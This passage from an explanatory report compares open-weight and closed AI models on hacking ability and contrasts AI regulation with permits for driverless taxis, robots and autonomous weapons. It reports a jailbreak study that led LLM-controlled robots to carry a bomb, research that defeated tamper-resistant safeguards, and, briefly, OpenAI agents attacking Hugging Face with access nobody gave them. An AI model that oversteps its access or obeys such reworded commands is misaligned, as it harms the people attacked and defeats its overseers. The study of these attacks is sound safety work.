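| DeepSWE, a public coding test | 77.9 | 74.2 | 59.1 | 71.3 |
| Amazon's private software tasks | 58.6 | 65.4 | 39.4 | 85.3 |
| Terminal-Bench Science, a public test | 35.7 | 21.3 | 3.1 | 61.2 |

K3.1 Pro beat Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE but was 27 points behind on Amazon's private tasks, so the DeepSWE result alone doesn't show that open models have caught up. Practice on public questions can't fully explain the difference, because the gap is almost as large on the science test, which is also public.

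A benchmark also stops being useful once most models score near the top. SemiAnalysis, a research company, therefore divides the years since 2022 into eras and judges each era by the tests that were used to measure the leading models at the time.

All these estimates compare open models with closed ones that outsiders can test. OpenAI and Anthropic have stronger models that they haven't released, so open models are further behind what those companies' own staff can use.

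### When an equivalent of Mythos Preview appeared

Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026 that it was withholding Claude Mythos Preview. Adding each lag to that date gives a rough forecast of when people could download something similar. The table also includes a July estimate from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which found that open models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

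| Estimate | Lag | Expected date of an open equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, general benchmarks | 93 days | July 9 |
| Epoch AI, general index | 4 months | August 7 |
| AISI, hacking tests | 4 to 7 months | August 7 to November 7 |
| Barry, hacking index | 6 to 7 months | October 7 to November 7 |

The general benchmarks gave too early a date for downloadable models to catch up at hacking. When the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3's hacking ability in July, it scored 32.2% overall, while the top US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). A month earlier, Uren (2026) had argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that freely available models were closing the gap and that it was no longer possible to keep these abilities from attackers. K3's result suggests that this argument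 was premature.

The hacking estimates were more accurate. K3.1 Pro's weights came out in early November, just under seven months after Anthropic's announcement. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first open-weight model to reach that level. On a small simulated company network, K3.1 Pro completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once, while Mythos 5 came close but did not succeed. Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models but enough to rule out a gap like the one in July.

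K3.1 Pro also didn't refuse any of AISI's hacking tasks, although AISI hadn't modified or jailbroken it. This is surprising, because it refused nearly all the direct requests from Struppek and colleagues. Perhaps it treated an exercise on a simulated network as legitimate security work.

AISI compared K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5, the June model, rather than with Mythos Preview, the withheld one. Mythos 5 had scored higher than Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, so K3.1 Pro probably matches Mythos Preview at attacking networks. It is less certain that K3.1 Pro is as good at finding unknown flaws in browsers and operating systems, the skill that worried Anthropic most. The simulated networks had no human defenders, and AISI cautions that success on them doesn't necessarily mean a model could break into a well-defended company.

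Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains that K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more training. The July test was therefore accurate for K3 but a poor guide to what K3's weights could become within about three months. Few groups have the skill and computing power to repeat Moonshot's work. Still, testers should try to improve an open model's dangerous skills before its release, because some of the people who download it will try to do the same.

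### What a temporary hold can achieve

For nearly seven months, an attacker who wanted a model as good as Mythos Preview had to get past Anthropic's checks or filters, use another company's closed model, or settle for a weaker open one. Anthropic's partners spent the first two months looking for software flaws, which helped wherever users installed the fixes in time.

Installing security fixes in time is becoming harder. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October test in which GLM-5.3 used Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users to build working attacks on six Firefox releases. The attacks cost roughly $1,000 each. Delaying a model's release achieves most when software makers use the time to deliver updates faster as well as to find more flaws.

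Holding back a closed model also gives warning. AISI treats the lag before open models catch up as advance notice of when an ability will be available without a closed developer's protections. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, has since broken through AISI's hardest simulated network, something neither K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 managed. If open models lag by four to seven months, an open equivalent would arrive between early January and early April 2027. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also expects open models to match today's best closed models in 2027. According to The Decoder, AISI warns that the shrinking gap leaves defenders less time to prepare.

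A company that withholds a model can't control when another developer releases a similar one. Even if Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview for five years, K3.1 Pro would still have come out in November.

### Safeguards that are harder to remove

If the restraints trained into a model survived retraining, its developer could publish the weights with much less risk. In 2024 researchers trained models to resist retraining meant to restore their harmful skills. Others soon found that modest changes to the retraining could defeat this protection.

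Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data has worked better. In 2025 researchers from EleutherAI, a non-profit, and AISI filtered text related to biological threats out of the data for a small model. The model did about as well on other subjects as it would have without the filtering. It also withstood extensive retraining on the missing material, far more than models whose protections were added after training. But it could still use dangerous information given to it, for example in a document or through a search tool, and agents routinely have access to both.

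Moonshot's cuts apply the same idea to hacking in a much larger model, with a much smaller effect. One likely reason is that hacking overlaps with ordinary programming. A model can write good software without knowing how to make a biological virus more infectious, but not without recognising faults in code, which is a large part of hacking. K3.1 Pro also started from K3, so it presumably kept whatever K3 had learned about hacking. Moonshot tested the model as released, so the result doesn't show how much of the missing ability a determined user could train back in.

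Some open models have no comparable restraints to remove. GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. As of 2026, filtering can delay some misuse of an open model, especially in biology, but no known method makes dangerous weights safe to publish.

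### Whether developers should publish

Moonshot argues that open weights improve security because more organisations can inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Anthropic expected far more organisations to need such tools than it could vet, which supports this argument. A hospital that can't send its code to an outside company could run K3.1 Pro on rented or private machines. But a criminal group can use the model on the same hospital's software and needs to find only one flaw the hospital missed.

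Open weights also let independent researchers retrain a model, examine its internal activity and publish an unwelcome finding without worrying that its developer will cut off their access. Developers could offer outsiders similar access on secure computers, as Anthropic does for METR, but then each developer chooses its own examiners. For research on the safety of open models themselves, there is no good substitute for the weights.

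Mozilla's main concern is that a few companies could become gatekeepers. It describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model small enough to run on a phone without a signal. "None of them asked permission," writes Mozilla's chief technology officer. The June shutdown of Anthropic's models illustrates this concern, because it would not have affected a company running its own copy of an open model.

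These arguments are strong for most open models but weaker for the most powerful ones. A rule that covered only models above a danger threshold would not affect the farmers Mozilla describes, because a cassava model is no use to a hacker. It would do more to weaken the competition that keeps prices down, because the open models that put the most pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic are those closest to the frontier. In Mozilla's September comparison, the best open model scored three points below the closed leader on a general index and cost 60% as much.

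People who favour publishing weights often reply that one more release changes little, since attackers already have something nearly as good. For example, DeepSeek's model outscored K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's hacking test. The argument may hold for each release on its own, but every developer can make it by pointing to the others' models, and the tools available to attackers keep improving.

A ban on publishing weights would be hard to make effective. According to Mozilla, Washington debated one in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. An American ban would have stopped Amazon from publishing Ergo but not Moonshot from publishing a stronger model, which Americans could still have downloaded from a foreign site. A shared rule that outsiders must test the strongest models before anyone publishes the weights would delay releases by a few weeks. That delay is easier to justify than it would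 be for a closed model, because nobody can recall weights once they are published.

### Leaked and stolen weights

Weights can also become public without the developer deciding to release them. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models to approved researchers. Within about a week, somebody had posted a link to the weights on a public forum, leaving Meta with no more control over them than if it had published them itself.

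Theft of a model's weights could be worse than an open release. After an open release, defenders and researchers get the model on the same day as attackers. A thief, or a government that employs one, has good reason to keep the theft secret. The developer might then go on relying on account checks and filters that no longer keep out the people it most wants to exclude.

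## AI in vehicles, robots and weapons

A company that wants an AI to drive a taxi through San Francisco needs permission from two state agencies, while a developer in the United States can publish a powerful model's weights without government approval.

| Machine or model | Who must approve it | Who can stop it later |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxi in California | Two state agencies | The same agencies, or the company |
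| Humanoid robot in an American warehouse | Nobody has to approve its AI | The employer or the robot's maker |
| Autonomous weapon for the US military | Senior Pentagon officials, in most cases | The military |
| AI model that operates computers | Usually nobody outside the developer | The developer, unless it has published the weights |

### Two permits for a driverless taxi

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a driverless car may use public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission decides whether the car may carry paying passengers, according to its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, has both permissions.

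Under rules described in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test its autonomous vehicles first with a safety driver on board and then without one. Each stage requires 50,000 miles of testing for ordinary cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks. The company can then apply for a deployment permit, which lets it run the vehicles commercially.

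Waymo's application to the DMV includes a safety case, which the department can ask outside experts about. OpenAI writes safety cases too, and its own staff accepted the one that failed in September. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the department to be satisfied that the cars pose no "unreasonable risk" of accident, injury or death. The rules don't put a number on "unreasonable", so the standard is about as vague as OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" severe harm, the main difference being that a public agency applies the DMV's standard.

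The utilities commission concentrates on passengers. For instance, Waymo has to explain how it will deal with a hostile person near the car or help a blind customer find the right vehicle. In May 2026 the commission's staff asked how Waymo keeps unaccompanied children out of its cars.

Waymo has expanded one area at a time. In August 2023 the commission let it charge for driverless rides in San Francisco and part of San Mateo County. Parts of Los Angeles followed in 2024 and San José in 2025. The DMV approved a much larger area on November 21, 2025, but the commission didn't approve paid rides there until August 14, 2026, almost nine months later.

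San Diego's public transport agency had objected to that expansion. It feared that stalled cars would block its trolley tracks, and it argued that cities should have a say in whether driverless taxis come at all. The commission's staff ruled that these were questions of general policy, which they couldn't consider in a review of one company's passenger plan. Under the DMV's rules, a company has to notify local authorities before it starts, but it doesn't need their permission.

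### What a permit limits

Each permit covers an "operational design domain", meaning the places, road types, speeds, hours and weather the company designed the car for. The company must certify that the car is designed so that it cannot drive itself outside that domain.

The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* shows how much the limits varied in March 2025:

| Company and permit | Where | When | Weather | Speed |
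|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeRide, driverless testing | San José and Santa Clara | Daytime | Up to light rain | 50 mph |
| Zoox, driverless testing | Part of San Francisco | Any time | Up to light rain and fog | 45 mph |
| Mercedes-Benz, deployment | Listed freeways and highways | Daytime | No heavy fog, snowstorms or flooding | 40 mph |
| Waymo, deployment | Listed parts of the Bay Area and Los Angeles | Any time | All rain and fog | All speeds |

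A company needs new approval before it runs its cars on a different type of road, in another area or at different hours, or raises their top speed by more than 15 mph. For an ordinary car, the company has to drive at least 25,000 test miles to support the request.

The DMV can also restrict operations in small steps by shrinking the fleet, closing an area, shortening the hours or requiring a human in the car again. It normally gives 30 days' notice, but it can act at once if it finds an "imminent hazard". The company then has five days to request a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days of the request. The restriction stays in force meanwhile. The DMV's director hears the case or appoints an officer from the department's staff to do so.

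That appeal is not very independent. Still, Waymo can read the rules in advance and knows it can get a restriction lifted by sending data to the DMV showing that it has fixed the problem. Anthropic had no such procedure when the Commerce Department restricted its models in June.

The DMV has also used its stronger powers against Cruise, a competitor of Waymo. Cruise received its deployment permit on the same day as Waymo in 2021, but later lost both that permit and its permit to test without a driver, according to a California State Assembly paper.

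### The freeway ban of November 11

Waymo began offering the public freeway rides in November 2025. It stopped them in May 2026 after its cars had driven into closed work zones. In June it recalled 3,871 cars, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. The cars stayed off freeways until they received a software update to fix the problem. Waymo told federal regulators that its cars had entered closed work zones more than a dozen times, then returned to freeways later in the year.

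On November 5 three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes a video in which an officer swerves in front of the car to slow it down.

California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, and the public learned of it on November 17. *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that the ban applied to both the deployment permit and the driverless-testing permit. Waymo then also suspended freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. The company can still test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car, and its taxis still use ordinary streets.

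Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and said there were no injuries or collisions on Route 101. The DMV cited "recurring incursions" that earlier corrections hadn't stopped (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The DMV has the stronger argument, because Waymo had already paused, recalled its cars and returned, and its cars then made the same kind of mistake again where people may be working on foot.

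The DMV wants evidence that the cars can handle work zones, emergency vehicles and similar hazards before it reopens the freeways to them. It hasn't given a date. At the end of November, the car site Carscoops reported that Waymo had issued two safety recalls on the same day, one of which still had no fix.

### How Waymo arrives at 82%

Waymo calculates that its cars have been in 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been. The estimate is based on about 271 million miles driven with nobody at the wheel through June 2026, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles.

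Waymo counts all its crashes, whoever was at fault, and estimates how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, describes how an earlier comparison calculated the human figure from state mileage records and police-reported crashes, matched by vehicle type, road type and location.

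Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company's estimate that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That works out to about 185 crashes for Waymo and 1,026 for human drivers. For serious injuries the reduction is 95%, or 55 crashes, which leaves Waymo with only about three, so a few more would change the percentage noticeably.

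An outside study had similar findings to Waymo's own, which deserve some suspicion because the company was studying its own product. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, compared 50 million driverless Waymo miles with 222 billion human ones. Waymo's records include small bumps that people often don't report, so the institute counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile. Injury crashes were 81% lower, almost the same as Waymo's figure.

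Waymo's advantage over human drivers varied by city, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). Its crash rate was 76% lower than theirs in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was slightly higher, although the sample there was small.

This evidence doesn't show whether the cars are safe on freeways. According to an earlier version of Waymo's safety page, the human benchmarks are for surface streets, and the company had offered public freeway rides for only a few months of the period. A low average can also hide a specific weakness. On November 5, three Waymo cars drove into the same closure. The cars run much the same software, so a fault in how they recognise a closed lane can affect the whole fleet, whereas human drivers make different mistakes from one another.

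### Humanoid robots

General-purpose robots are far less common than their publicity suggests. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped roughly 13,000 humanoid robots worldwide in 2025, most of them Chinese. The 2026 total is probably much higher. Many of the robots went to researchers, schools and shows, so shipments are a poor measure of how many work outside laboratories.

Some robots do work in warehouses and factories. In November 2025 Agility Robotics said its Digit robots had moved more than 100,000 plastic containers at a warehouse in Georgia. The same month, Figure AI said its robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW factory in South Carolina. Both are manufacturers' figures for narrow, repetitive tasks. Digit also worked in an area kept apart from people, which is a form of containment.

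The main international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, was written with arms bolted to the floor in mind. Cutting the power usually makes such an arm safe. A two-legged robot that loses power falls over, possibly onto someone, so an ordinary emergency stop can be dangerous. ISO began work on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to keep their balance. ISO 13482 covers robots that assist people, including at home.

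These standards mostly cover force, speed, stopping and falling. They are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, and they don't include tests of whether a robot will follow a harmful instruction. In the United States, no federal agency has to approve the AI model that drives a robot before an employer uses the robot. The employer must keep the workplace safe, but inspectors generally learn of a failure after it has happened.

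The European Union planned to go a little further with its 2023 Machinery Regulation, which is due to apply from January 2027 and requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. This requirement may still not cover the most important model in a robot. If a language model plans the robot's tasks and a separate, conventional controller stops its arms near people, the manufacturer can argue that only the controller performs a safety function.

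Tests of whether robots refuse harmful commands have had discouraging results, though the tests are old by AI standards. In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024), Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues attacked three systems controlled by language models: a simulated self-driving car, a wheeled robot and a commercial robot dog. The systems mostly refused harmful commands given directly. The researchers then used an automated method to reword the commands, often with a 100% success rate, including for requests to carry a bomb to a target or spy on people.

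In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2025), researchers at King's College London and Carnegie Mellon University asked the models behind several chatbots which commands a robot should accept. Without any jailbreak, every model approved at least one command that could cause serious harm, and the models overwhelmingly approved taking away a person's wheelchair, crutch or cane.

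That mistake shows why a chatbot's restraints may not carry over to a robot. The instruction "Move the wheelchair to the hall" sounds harmless, but carrying it out could harm someone who needs the chair. Newer models are probably better at noticing such risks, but nobody has to demonstrate that before selling a robot.

### Who signs for an autonomous weapon

Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude in lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which it last revised in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator.

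US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires designers of autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban these weapons or require a person to approve each shot. A commander might exercise that judgement by choosing the area, the time and the kind of target, then leave the weapon to find the target itself. Critics would prefer a firmer rule, because "appropriate" lets the military decide how much judgement is enough.

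Besides the usual legal reviews and testing, most autonomous weapons need senior approval twice:

1. Before formal development, three officials must agree: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.
2. Before the military fields the weapon, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must agree again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.

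Some weapons are exempt from this review, including supervised systems that defend a ship or base against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. The deputy secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

The first signature comes much earlier than anything American rules require for commercial AI. OpenAI, for example, needed nobody's permission to train the model that attacked Hugging Face. But everyone who signs for a weapon works for the organisation that wants to use it, and the defense secretary can rewrite the directive, so in these respects the directive is more like a company's safety framework than a DMV permit.

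The Pentagon is also planning an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone efforts together. An internal memo of November 30 sets a target for it to begin operating by October 1, 2027, according to DefenseScoop's December 2026 report, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. A single command could make it easier to identify who is responsible when a drone attacks the wrong target. But it would also have a strong interest in getting more drones into service, which makes approval from outside the command more important.

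### The decision in Geneva

No international treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, although the laws of war apply to them. Governments have discussed the subject for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 member states.

More than 100 states wanted a new law, and seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. But the convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. After all-night talks, the conference settled early on November 21 for a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. This account comes from the Guardian, as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026).

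That article blames Russia for the failure. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also blame the United States, which had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. Experts now have two years to write a text.

Whether this is progress is partly a matter of opinion. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, in The Science Diplomat, emphasises that governments will now draft a text, while Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, stresses that they couldn't agree to negotiate a binding ban. The consensus rule still applies, so any state that objected in November can object to the finished text. Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as governments did for landmines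 in the 1990s, but it wouldn't bind the military powers that stayed out.

### Why a car needs permission and a model usually doesn't

Waymo has to get approval before its cars can use a new type of road. An AI agent can work on computers in any country from the day its developer releases it, and federal review of new American models is voluntary.

The usual justification is that a car can kill a pedestrian who never agreed to the risk, and nobody can undo the death. With an AI model, a person can more often catch a mistake before it does harm, or restore the files it damaged. States also own the roads and have licensed drivers for a century, so the DMV only had to extend an existing power.

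Driving is also easier to test than the work of a general-purpose model, because it is one task with familiar ways to fail and a human crash rate for comparison. A general-purpose model may write a sales letter and then administer a hospital's network. Even a test of 50,000 tasks would not cover everything its customers might ask of it.

Slow approval can also cause harm. If Waymo's figures are right, its cars have about three fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers. The utilities commission took months to decide on the last expansion, and in that time some people may have been hurt in crashes that a driverless taxi would have avoided. Opponents of licensing for AI models similarly argue that it would delay software repairs and medical research.

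These are good reasons to treat the two differently, but they have weakened as models have become agents. An agent that breaks into a hospital's network can also hurt people who never agreed to the risk, and a serious enough attack could do far more damage than a single taxi could.

Permits are possible even though general models are hard to test. The DMV has to decide only whether a Waymo car is safe on the roads listed in its permit. A regulator could similarly require permission for particular kinds of access, such as control of a power grid or a hospital's drug pumps, rather than for the model itself. The many businesses that use the same model for paperwork would then not need a permit. This rule would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents there used access that nobody had given them.

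A permit for AI agents would be harder to enforce than one for driverless cars. Other drivers could film a Waymo passing the highway patrol, and the DMV closed the freeways to Waymo within days. Few people can see what an agent does on someone else's server, and in July even OpenAI was slow to recognise its own agents. A regulator could withdraw an agent's permit as quickly as the DMV acted only if there were reliable logs and a duty to report incidents.
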